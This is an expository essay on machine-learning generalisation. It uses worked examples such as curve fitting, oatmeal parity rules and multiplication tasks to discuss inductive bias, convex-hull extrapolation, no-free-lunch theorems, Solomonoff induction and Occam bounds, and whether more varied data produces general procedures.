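# Can varied training data let a learning algorithm generalise beyond it, and can such a system be specified?

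## What it means to generalise beyond the training data

In machine learning, people give a program examples instead of step-by-step instructions. A learning algorithm takes in examples and returns a rule that can give answers for cases that were not among them. Researchers call success on those other cases generalisation. A spam filter that recognised only the messages it had trained on would be useless, so everyone in the field wants generalisation of some kind. People disagree about how far it can go and whether more varied examples extend it, and they often use the same words for different things.

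### A curve through three points

Suppose a physicist sets a dial to 0, 0.5 and 1 and gets readings of 0, 0.25 and 1. She wants a rule that predicts the reading at setting 3.

The parabola y = x² passes through all three points and gives 9 at x = 3. The cubic y = x² + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1) also passes through them, because the added term is zero at each, but it gives 24. Subtracting the term instead gives another cubic through the same points, with a value of −6. Although the parabola and the first cubic differ by 15 at x = 3, they never differ by more than 0.05 between 0 and 1, so hardly anyone looking at a graph of the measured range would care which one they had.

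More readings inside the range do little to determine the curve outside it. A fourth exact reading at 0.25 rules out that cubic, but a curve with more bends can fit all four. Even with eleven evenly spaced readings, some polynomial passes through all of them, stays within a hundred-millionth of x² everywhere between 0 and 1, and is still off by 15 at setting 3.

The set of rules that an algorithm can choose from is its hypothesis class. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes learning in statistical theory as the choice of one final rule from that class. If the physicist's class holds only polynomials of degree two or less, only one candidate fits the three points, and the answer is 9. If the class also includes cubics, infinitely many candidates fit. Whatever makes the algorithm return one of them rather than another is its inductive bias. Tom Mitchell's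 standard definition from 1980, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", other than agreement with the examples. Preferences for short formulas or smooth curves are inductive biases. A statistician may express such a preference as a prior, which assigns a weight to each rule before any data arrive. Every learner needs some such preference, as the no-free-lunch theorems make precise, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the standard theory leaves the choice to people.

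An inductive bias can exist without anyone having written it down. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small neural networks (rules with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training) fitted to x² between −3 and 3. The graph of such a network's output is a chain of straight segments. Extra examples moved the joints to better places and cut the error by almost a factor of ten, but they hardly changed the number of joints. Beyond the last example, the outermost segment continues in a straight line. In the physicist's case, a straight line that leaves the parabola at 1 with the slope the parabola has there would reach 5 at setting 3. The architecture would produce this line even if nobody believed that the relationship becomes straight at 1.

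The training distribution is the probability distribution that the readings come from. For example, the physicist might pick dial settings at random between 0 and 1. To check a rule, researchers usually hold back some of the examples as a test set and measure the rule's error on them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the requirement that training and test examples come from the same distribution as a contract. If the readings carried a little noise, the parabola and the cubic would both do well on such a test, since it has no settings above 1.

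### Three meanings of "beyond the data"

A new reading at 0.37 is beyond the training data in the sense that the algorithm never saw it. Doing well on that reading is same-distribution generalisation, the subject of most of classical learning theory.

The reading at 3 is different because the training distribution never produces that setting. Good performance on inputs or tasks that the training distribution makes rare or impossible is called out-of-distribution generalisation. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term for entirely new classes, such as an animal absent from the training pictures, while others also count a change of style or context, such as sketches of the same animals instead of photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists three ways a rule with almost no error on its training source can fail on new inputs. The inputs may lie in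 a region the source did not cover. The correct answers may follow a different rule for the new inputs, as when a spring stretched too far stops behaving like a spring. Or the learned rule may have relied on a shortcut that worked only in the training data, such as recognising boats by the water around them.

People also use "beyond the data" for ideas that nobody, including the system's designers, had when it was built. If the physicist's algorithm searches among polynomials, she supplied the idea of using them and deserves some of the credit for a right answer at 3. An algorithm that arrived at the concept of a polynomial with nothing of the sort built in would have contributed that idea itself.

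*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, draws a distinction that captures part of this. "System-centric" generalisation is handling situations that are new to the system, while "developer-aware" generalisation is handling situations that are new to both the system and its developer. A program that plays noughts and crosses by exhaustive search can handle every board, but on Chollet's account it does not generalise at all, because nothing about those boards was uncertain. His scale runs from new points in a known distribution, through unforeseen situations within one broad domain (such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen), to tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. However, a situation the developer did not foresee may not require a new idea. A self-driving car, for example, might get through a junction that no engineer foresaw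 by braking and steering in ordinary ways.

Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the next. Low error on held-out readings between 0 and 1 is evidence about 0.37, but the parabola and the cubic both achieve it, so it gives no reason to predict 9 rather than 24 at 3. A correct answer at 3 is evidence that the parabola was the better rule to pick. It does not show whether the algorithm or the physicist made parabolas available, and it is no evidence that the algorithm could produce a kind of rule she had not thought of. A claim that a system "generalises beyond its training data" could mean any of the three, so it is worth checking which one the experiment tested.

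### Interpolation, extrapolation and the convex hull

With one input, interpolation means estimating a value between known points and extrapolation means estimating one past them. With more than one input, "between" is usually defined using the convex hull of the known points. For nails in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Estimating a value at a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and estimating one at a point outside it is extrapolation.

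Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, distinguishes two ways of generalising beyond the known data. Often the known points all lie on a flat slice of a larger space, such as a line drawn across a plane. Ord uses "extrapolation" for new points further along the slice and "hyperpolation" for points off it. One of his examples is a wavy curve with the equation cos(√(x² + 400)). This curve is a slice through a circular ripple, cos(r), where r is the distance from a centre 20 units to the side of the slice. The ripple has a simpler equation, without the seemingly arbitrary 400, and it gives a height at every point of the plane, including points off the measured line. Ord grants that infinitely many other surfaces contain the same slice. Choosing the ripple relies on a preference for simplicity, so hyperpolation also depends on inductive bias.

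The hull is a poor test of novelty for data such as images, because almost every new point falls outside it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* to argue against the explanation that neural networks succeed because they interpolate. An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which means thousands of dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than all the old points in even one direction, and more dimensions give more directions in which that can happen. Volume also concentrates near the edge as dimensions increase. A disc has about 10% of its area within the outer 5% of its radius, while a 100-dimensional ball has more than 99% of its volume there.

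Balestriero and colleagues rely on a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. Suppose we draw N points at random from a ball in d dimensions, then draw one more. As d grows, the chance that the extra point falls inside the convex hull of the others goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem applies to the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, the threshold for 100 dimensions is about 11 trillion points.

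The three researchers also tested real images, which are not random points in a ball, from the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (about a million larger ones). As they kept more pixels, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially. They then repeated the test using some of the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture. With 10 numbers, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR.

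These test images come from the same collections as the training images, and networks classify most such images correctly. If "outside the hull" meant "novel", passing nearly any routine test would count as a feat of extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data varying in many independent ways require extrapolation in this sense even when the source has not changed. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) called the hull computation useless once the dimensions outnumber the data points.

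Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric argument but disputes which space it should be applied to. He took the last hidden layer of some small networks, which describes each image by 128 numbers, and trained a second network to compress and rebuild that description. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in this compressed space nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training examples. With 16 numbers about half did, which let him test whether being inside the hull mattered. It mattered less, and less reliably, than distance to the nearest training example. Points outside the hull but near a training example were likely to be classified correctly, and even inside the hull, errors became more likely with distance from the training examples.

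Balestriero and colleagues had already partly answered this argument. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the hull of the rest, and showed that common methods for plotting data in two dimensions make many of them appear to lie inside, so apparent interpolation can be a product of compression. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed space is more than a visualisation because he checked that compression preserved accuracy, though he tested only simple networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Either way, the hull is a poor test of novelty, since almost all new inputs fall outside it in one set of coordinates and almost none do in another. Distance from the training data is a better test, which is a reason to speak of coverage, the part of the space of possible inputs or tasks that the training data come close to. Distance also depends on the choice of coordinates, so coverage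 is easiest to state in experiments where the researchers built the space themselves.

### More data and more varied data

The physicist can take a hundred more readings between 0 and 1, or one at 2. At 0.25 her parabola and her cubic differ by about 0.05, which a slightly noisy instrument would hide. At 2 they differ by 3, which is 64 times as much.

Zewe (2022), in *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, gives an example from photographs. If every Ford Thunderbird in a training set is shown from the front, a network may fail to recognise one shown from the side, even after training on millions of car pictures. Zewe reports experiments by Xavier Boix of MIT and colleagues that held the number of images fixed and varied how many viewpoints they showed. Networks trained on more viewpoints did better on viewpoints they had not seen, but somewhat worse on those they had.

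Results in robotics are similar, with an exception. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites a finding that dropping a quarter of the tasks while keeping 97% of the data harmed RT-1, a robot-control model, as much as discarding up to 49% of the data. *EgoVerse* (2026), which trains robots on video of people at work, found that past a moderate amount of footage, filming in new scenes helped more than filming more in the old ones. But *HubEgo-100K* also cites a 2026 experiment by Long and colleagues with a fixed budget of 200,000 clips, in which more variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone brought no consistent gain. Adding variety often helps more than adding data, but which kind of variety matters seems to depend on the task.

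"Diversity" is ambiguous. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reviews some work that uses it to mean the number of colours an object can have, and other work that uses it to mean the number of training tasks. Neither count measures how far apart the tasks are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, separate number from spread by treating each task as a direction, represented by a point on the surface of a sphere. They draw training tasks from a cap around one pole and adjust the width of the cap and the number of tasks independently. A training set can therefore contain two thousand nearly alike tasks from a narrow cap, or just four tasks from the whole sphere that can be very different. Here, "task diversity" covers both number and spread, treated as separate quantities.

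### Five views

Some hold that data alone never determine what is true outside them, so a learner's success there comes from assumptions that happen to suit the world. Others think that with enough variety a learner stops relying on a collection of special cases and acquires a general procedure, which then works on tasks unlike those it trained on. Sceptics accept many of the same results but say that variety has only enlarged the region the learner covers, and that performance still declines at the edge of that region. A fourth group thinks variety is useful because it reveals which relations stay the same across environments (the settings in which people collect data or a system acts), and that a learner has to seek out those relations to be reliable in a new environment. The last view, from the philosophy of science, is that new knowledge starts as a conjecture, which can be tested against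 data but not derived from them.

Someone can hold more than one of these five positions. For example, they can think that all generalisation rests on assumptions and also that varied training produces general procedures if those assumptions are good. The remaining disagreements are about what a learner does outside a training region with a known boundary, how much of a system's generality comes from its designers, and whether anyone can specify or test its behaviour where there are no data.

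## The view that no data generalise without assumptions

Doubts about whether observations can justify conclusions about unobserved cases are much older than machine learning. In a 1739 passage quoted on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the philosopher David Hume argued that even after seeing two things regularly occur together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about things outside our experience.

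*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes Hume's argument as a fork. Logic cannot establish that bread, which has nourished people so far, will nourish them tomorrow, because there is no contradiction in bread ceasing to be food. Experience cannot establish it either. Such regularities have usually continued, but that is evidence about tomorrow only if the future resembles the past, which is the point in question. Karl Popper later rejected induction altogether on these grounds. People who build learning algorithms have mostly drawn a milder conclusion, that a learner needs some assumption its data do not supply.

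The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that "nature is regular" is too vague to be that assumption. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes Goodman's example. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The next one will be green if emeralds go on being green, but blue if they go on being grue. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions observation, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed, green if not) would have to mention observation to define "green". The physicist's curves raise the same problem, since the parabola and the cubic both continue the pattern in her three readings.

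Mitchell, who gave inductive bias its standard definition, applied the point to computer programs in 1980. Suppose a learner has no bias, so every possible yes/no rule that fits the examples counts equally. For any new case, exactly half of those rules give "yes" and half give "no". The learner can repeat the examples it has stored but has no grounds for classifying any other case.

### Seven of eight inputs

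Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, developed this into what people now call the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning (learning from examples labelled with the right answers). Suppose we count each answer as right or wrong and look only at inputs outside the training set. Then every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged, with equal weight, over all possible ways of assigning the right answers.

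Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal, each of which is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Three bits describe a bowl, so there are eight kinds, from 000 to 111. A labelling marks each kind as tasty or not, so 2⁸ = 256 labellings are possible.

Suppose a learner sees the correct labels of seven kinds and then predicts the eighth. The 256 possible labellings form 128 pairs whose members differ only on the eighth kind. The learner receives the same training data for both members of a pair, so it gives the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other. It is therefore right for half of the 256 labellings. This holds however the learner works, whether it is a neural network, a coin flip, or a rule that always answers "tasty".

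After the learner has seen six kinds, four labellings remain possible. Whatever it guesses for the last two kinds, both guesses are right under one of these labellings, only one guess is right under two of them, and both are wrong under the fourth, so average accuracy on those two kinds is again 50%.

A training set with seven of the eight possible inputs is as varied as it can be while leaving something to predict. If 111 is the missing input, the learner has already seen 011, 101 and 110, which each differ from it by a single bit. Its average accuracy on 111 is still 50%, so variety in the inputs alone cannot make a learner generalise.

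This result depends on the restriction to unseen inputs. If someone draws bowls at random from all eight kinds, a learner that has memorised seven of them will be right 15 times in 16 on average, because most of the bowls will be of kinds it has seen. Most learning theory measures error this way, counting inputs that were in the training data. Wolpert excluded them and concluded that a low training error, a large training set and a class of limited flexibility do not together make a low error on unseen inputs likely. He drew a similar conclusion about cross-validation, the standard practice of testing algorithms on held-back examples and choosing the one that does best. On the equal-weight average, choosing the one that does worst works just as well.

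### Varied relative to what

Now suppose the labelling is known to be one of only eight parity rules, one for each choice of three bits a = a₁a₂a₃. The 1s in a pick out positions in the input x. The label is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. The label is therefore a·x mod 2, the remainder when a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ is divided by 2.

The labels of 001, 010 and 100 together now identify the rule, because each of these inputs contains a single 1 and so its label is one of the bits of a. The learner can then label the other five inputs without error.

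The inputs 001, 010 and 011 do not achieve this, although there are just as many of them. The label of 011 is always the sum of the other two labels, mod 2, so it adds no information. The bit a₁ stays unknown, so two rules still fit the data, and they disagree on all four inputs that begin with 1.

The members of the first training set lie further apart, but that does not make the set more varied for every learner. In a different family of rules, the label depends only on how many 1s the input contains. There are four possible counts and so 16 rules. For a learner that chooses among these, 001, 010 and 100 are three copies of the same example, while 011 is informative because it has a new count.

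| Rules the learner can choose from | Left after 001, 010, 100 | Left after 001, 010, 011 |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 labellings | 32 | 32 |
| The 8 parity rules | 1 | 2 |
| The 16 counting rules | 8 | 4 |

The training set that is better for one family is worse for the other, and with no restriction on the hypotheses, neither helps predict the rest. Variety therefore helps only relative to a hypothesis class. Someone who recommends filming robots in more kitchens, rather than filming one kitchen for longer, relies on a belief about which differences between kitchens matter to the right rule. That belief may be well founded, but it has to come from something other than the video.

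A restricted class of rules can also exclude the right one. Suppose the true label is 1 whenever the input contains any 1 at all. The inputs 001, 010 and 100 then all have label 1, and the parity learner settles on a = 111. It then mislabels 011, 101 and 110, even though it fits every training example. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) described this difficulty in early learning programs, which could not learn a rule that had no expression in the language their programmers had fixed. They proposed a program that could extend its own language. More varied training data also helps here, because if 011 were added with its label of 1, no parity rule would fit all the examples, and the assumption would be shown to be false.

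### An architecture as an assumption

The argument also applies to neural networks, even though nobody gives them a list of eight permitted rules. A large enough network can approximate almost any curve inside the training region, but its architecture and training method lead it to one kind of continuation rather than another outside that region.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out which kind for networks made of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Like the small networks fitted to x² earlier, such a network must eventually continue in a straight line. Xu and colleagues proved that along any line leading away from the origin, the slope settles to a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments, the predictions became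 nearly straight almost immediately outside the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always scored above 0.99, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

A ReLU network can therefore match a rule far from its training data only if the rule is nearly linear in each direction. The networks did well on linear functions but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root ones.

Xu and colleagues proved that if the true rule is linear and the training region contains points in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the true rule everywhere, even arbitrarily far from the data. With d inputs, 2d examples are enough if one lies in each of d perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each of those. When the researchers held one input constant in the training data, or let some inputs take only one sign, the errors outside the data were much larger. They connect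 this to sets of pictures in which camels appear only in deserts, which lack some combinations of animal and background.

This may be the clearest case in which varied data provably let a learner generalise beyond the training region, and it depends on the architecture matching the rule. Covering every direction would not help a ReLU network extrapolate a parabola, but changing its units would. When Xu and colleagues replaced ReLU with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic functions well. Four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

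The same researchers studied graph networks, which process points joined by links, on tasks such as finding the shortest path. These networks generalised to larger graphs than they had trained on if the designers had built the task's non-linear steps into the architecture or the inputs. Within the training distribution, building in those steps made little difference, since the network could learn to approximate them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right steps takes knowledge of the task or a long search through possible models.

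The proofs cover idealised two-layer networks with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. The straight-line behaviour also appeared in experiments with networks of other depths and widths. These results do not establish how a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, behaves outside its training data, though it too must extrapolate in some way.

### A preference for simple rules

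Critics of the no-free-lunch theorem usually accept the mathematics but object to averaging over all labellings equally. Giving all 256 labellings equal weight means assuming that a coin flip decided each label. The labels already seen then carry no information about the others, so all learners do equally badly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this criticism to a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who described a world where all labellings are equally likely as one in which learning is impossible by definition.

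Wolpert replied that other weightings are possible, but for every one that favours algorithm A over B there is another that favours B over A, so anyone who prefers A has to show that the real world has the right weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because he introduced a probability distribution over worlds and gave no reason to believe in one, let alone in the uniform one. They accept a weaker claim that requires no averaging: for any fixed procedure that turns data into a rule, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert draws implications for science as a whole and also reviews some "free lunch" theorems that suggest the opposite.

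The oatmeal example shows that a weak assumption is enough to move the learner's predictions away from 50%. Suppose the eight parity rules share half the total weight equally, and the remaining 248 labellings share the other half equally. Every labelling is still possible, but each parity rule starts with more weight than any other labelling. If the seven labels the learner sees fit a parity rule, two labellings remain for the eighth input. The parity rule has a weight of 1/16 and the other labelling 1/496, so the learner should be about 97% confident in the parity answer. If the seven labels fit no parity rule, each answer has a probability of 50%. Variety also matters under these weights. After the learner sees the labels for 001, 010 and 100, the parity answer for 111 has a probability of about 74%, whereas after 001, 010 and 011 both answers for 111 remain at 50%.

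Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. He recommends letting the learner choose from a very large class while favouring some members over others, instead of ruling most of them out. His example is a polynomial with powers up to 15 and a penalty that rises with the power, so that high powers appear only if they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems of varying complexity, at every size of training set, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15. For the physicist's three points, a steeply rising penalty would favour the parabola over the cubic.

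That still leaves the question of which rules to favour. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer meant for every problem, which was to favour whatever a short computer program can produce. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a brief guide to the field, explains his prior with a computer that reads coin flips as its program. A particular program of ten bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and each extra bit halves the chance. The prior weight of a sequence is the total probability of all the programs whose output starts with it. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, usually written K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have a K close to a million.

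Solomonoff's method predicts the next item in a sequence by combining the predictions of all these programs, weighted by their probabilities and by how well each has done so far. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short derivation of why such a mixture does well. A predictor's loss depends on the probability it gave to what happened, with a loss of one bit for a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and zero for certainty. The mixture gives a whole sequence at least the probability that any one component gives it, multiplied by that component's initial weight. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the component's by at most log₂(1/weight) bits, however long the sequence.

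Suppose a component with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ predicts the sequence perfectly and so has zero loss. The mixture's total loss is then at most 100 bits. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next item a probability of a half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states Solomonoff's version for random sources, in which the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) stresses, the only condition is that some computer program could generate the true probabilities.

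This condition is far weaker than a list of eight parity rules, and it does not require the source to stay the same over time. A sequence may be a million zeros followed by ones for ever, since a short program can print that too. But the bound limits the number of errors, not when they happen. After a million zeros, the predictor on any ordinary computer will be almost certain that the next item is a zero, and it will be wrong, an error the bound easily allows. A limit on the lifetime total therefore offers little protection to someone who has to act on the first prediction in a new region, as the physicist does at setting 3.

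Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to run. Sterkenburg gives a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence it never learns by computing its probabilities at each step and choosing an item to which it gives a half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. So no computable method succeeds on every computable sequence, which is a no-free-lunch result without averaging. Sterkenburg adds that computability is an assumption about nature, even if a generous one, and that it is hard to see how anyone would check it.

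### Whether real data and real networks are simple

The practical questions are whether the learners people can run have something like Solomonoff's preference, and whether it helps with the problems people care about. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the answer to both is yes.

Goldblum and colleagues begin with a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. If the labels of a large dataset are random, then with high probability no classifier with a short description does much better than guessing, even on the data themselves. This is because a short, accurate classifier would compress the labels, since one could record the classifier and its mistakes instead of every label. Random labels can rarely be compressed. For instance, at most one bit string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. But real labels compress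 well. When they used trained networks to compress the labels of many tabular datasets and of the CIFAR image collections, the compressed labels were far too small for random labelling to be a believable explanation.

For the learners, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the resulting images to a network designed for photographs. Nearby pixels were unrelated, so its designers' assumptions about images were useless. The network still did well, and an error bound based on its compressed size was close to its actual error.

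They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which the formula (2 + i) × i generates. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and larger versions assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than coin flips would.

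So there is good evidence that neural networks favour simple rules without explicit instructions to do so, and that this helps on a wide range of datasets. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. Their results are evidence against the common inference that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, but not against the view that generalisation needs assumptions, because a preference for simple rules is an assumption, and Goldblum and colleagues treat it as one. They also distinguish the existence of unlearnable problems from failure on out-of-distribution inputs, and their evidence concerns the former. The tables of flight delays were new to the network's architecture, but the network trained on each table before being tested on it.

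Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms without claiming that the world is simple. They point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. One such algorithm picks the rule in the class with the fewest training errors. Given enough independent examples from one source, that rule performs nearly as well as the best in the class, whichever class the user supplied. An algorithm that instead picks the rule with the most training errors does nearly as badly as the worst in the class. This is a clear reason to prefer the first algorithm, and it holds despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

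On this view, Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all inductive reasoning. Each inference rests on its own local assumptions, which people can discuss one at a time. An engineer who assumes that a spring behaves linearly up to a certain load is not relying on a general principle that nature is uniform. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the local assumptions need support too, that this support will usually be inductive, and that the chain of support has no obvious end. They say the theorems do not change the problem of induction.

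### Simple in which language?

Goodman's emerald problem also applies to simplicity, because the length of the shortest program depends on which operations the programming language provides. In school algebra, x² is shorter than x² + x(x − 0.5)(x − 1), but in a language with a single symbol for that cubic, the cubic has length one and the parabola needs a correction term. Neth makes the same point about Solomonoff's prior. On a natural machine, a string of zeros that continues with zeros is simpler than one that switches to ones, but on what he calls a "gruesome" machine the order is reversed, and the predictor gives the switch a higher probability. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the general point that a suitable choice of machine can make any string as simple as one likes.

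Supporters of Solomonoff's approach answer that the choice of programming language changes the length of a string's shortest program by at most a constant. If one machine can imitate another by first reading a c-bit translator program, then the shortest program for any string is at most c bits longer on the first machine than on the second. The translator is the same for every string, so its length does not grow with the data. Over a long enough sequence its effect disappears, and different Solomonoff priors converge on the same predictions.

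This answer is correct, but it is less reassuring when c is large. If the true source has a 100-bit program on the other machine and the translator takes 10,000 bits, the limit on lifetime errors rises from 100 to 10,100. There is no general upper limit on c, since one can always design a machine that needs a longer translator. Convergence also depends on data arriving, so it helps least with the first cases in a region without data.

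Neth also argues that two of the supporters' replies conflict. When critics object that the prior is uncomputable, supporters reply that it has computable approximations. When critics object that the prior depends on the choice of starting language, supporters reply that the choice stops mattering because the different priors converge. But different computable approximations do not always converge on one another, so the guarantee of convergence holds only for a method that no one can run.

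A more modest defence is that nobody who uses Python or school algebra picked it after seeing the data to favour a particular answer, and that languages people find convenient have a good record of describing the world. That seems a fair reason to trust them, but the argument is inductive, so Hume would have questioned it.

### What the Occam bound guarantees

Simplicity enters modern learning theory mostly through a formula, which both Wilson and Goldblum and colleagues use. People often call it an Occam bound, after the medieval maxim that favours the simpler explanation. Let n be the number of training examples, K the length in bits of the shortest description of the chosen rule, and δ a small probability of being wrong about the guarantee. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

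error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

"Error" here is the proportion of wrong answers on new examples. If a rule is chosen before seeing the data, and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the chance that the rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). But a learner searches through many rules, and some will do well by luck, so the total risk δ is divided among them, with δ × 2^(−K) going to a rule of length K. These shares add up to no more than δ as long as no rule's description is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a rule's share and solving for ε gives the square root.

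With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits has a gap of about 0.06, so if it made no errors in training, it will get at most about 6% of new examples wrong. At 10,000 bits the gap is about 0.19. A rule that memorises 100,000 random yes/no labels needs about 100,000 bits, which makes the gap 0.59, consistent with the rule's actual error of 50% on new examples. Beyond roughly 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, the gap exceeds 1 and the formula no longer limits the error rate.

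A network with a million weights takes up far more than 36 kilobytes uncompressed, but trained networks can often be compressed. Wilson cites a bound of this type for a network with millions of weights that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. With at least 95% probability, the network's error is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues use the formula to explain why researchers who compare many models on one test set are rarely misled by the results. If they pick the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, its true error should be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error, with more than 99% probability, because specifying one model out of 100 million takes only about 27 bits.

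The choice of language also affects the gap that the formula gives. If a 1,000-bit rule needs a 10,000-bit translator, which is about 1,250 characters of text, its gap rises from 0.06 to almost 0.20. The guarantee holds in either language if the user chose that language before seeing the data.

The derivation does not require the truth to be simple. If the right rule is complicated, the short rules will make many training errors, which the user will see. Sterkenburg has built a justification of Occam's razor on this kind of reasoning. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it as an "honest epistemic justification" that does not require believing that the world is simple. The same paper doubts how far this carries over to practical decisions, because "simplicity" is a vague word.

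The derivation does assume that the examples are independent and that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so the bound guarantees only same-distribution generalisation. (Bounds for changed distributions exist, but they need an extra assumption about how the new source relates to the old.) Suppose the physicist takes 100,000 readings at settings between 0 and 1, and counts a prediction as wrong if it misses by more than 0.1. If the readings follow the parabola, both of her curves have zero training error, because they never differ by more than 0.05 in that range. If the parabola takes 50 bits to describe and the cubic 100, the formula limits their error rates on new readings in the range to about 1.4% and 1.9%. The cubic's limit is this low even though the cubic is off by 15 at setting 3, which is outside the range.

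A physicist who prefers short formulas will still predict 9 at that setting. Her confidence comes from the further belief that one rule, short in the language she uses, holds along the whole dial. The bound gives her no grounds for it. On this view, a reading at 2 is valuable because it can rule out alternatives. A result of 4 would eliminate the cubic, which predicts 7. Any polynomial that still agreed with all her readings and differed from the parabola at 3 would need at least a fourth power, and so a longer formula. More varied readings can keep lengthening the formulas that differ from the parabola in this way, but that matters only to someone who already counts length in her language as a reason against a rule.

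## The view that enough variety produces a general procedure

Many people who train large models accept that every learner needs assumptions, but think that weak ones, such as a preference for simple rules, are enough if the training is varied. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) state the principle in *π0.7*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence: "generalist capabilities emerge from training on large and diverse datasets". They point to language models, which can combine pieces of knowledge in new ways, and hope robots will be able to do the same.

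Researchers in meta-learning, who train a system on many tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly, also hope that enough variety will produce a general procedure. This hope motivated DiscoRL, a system that worked out its own learning rule from agents in many environments. It also fits Richard Sutton's advice in "The Bitter Lesson" to rely on general methods and computing power rather than built-in knowledge. One reason to expect a general procedure rather than a store of separate answers is that the procedure can take up less memory.

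### When a method is cheaper than a list

Suppose a learner's tasks are "multiply by 12", "multiply by 37" and so on, and the inputs are the 90 two-digit numbers. The learner can memorise 90 answers for each task, or it can use long multiplication, which needs the 100 products of single digits plus instructions for carrying and adding. If those instructions take up as much memory as 300 answers, long multiplication takes up as much as 400 answers, however many tasks there are. Memorising uses less memory for up to four tasks (360 answers), but long multiplication uses less from the fifth task on.

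Limited capacity forces a learner with room for 1,000 answers to switch to the method at the twelfth task, because it can memorise only 11 tasks and would otherwise get some answers wrong. A preference for short descriptions could bring the switch forward to five tasks. After the switch, the learner can multiply by 58 even if that task was not in its training, because the steps are the same for every multiplier.

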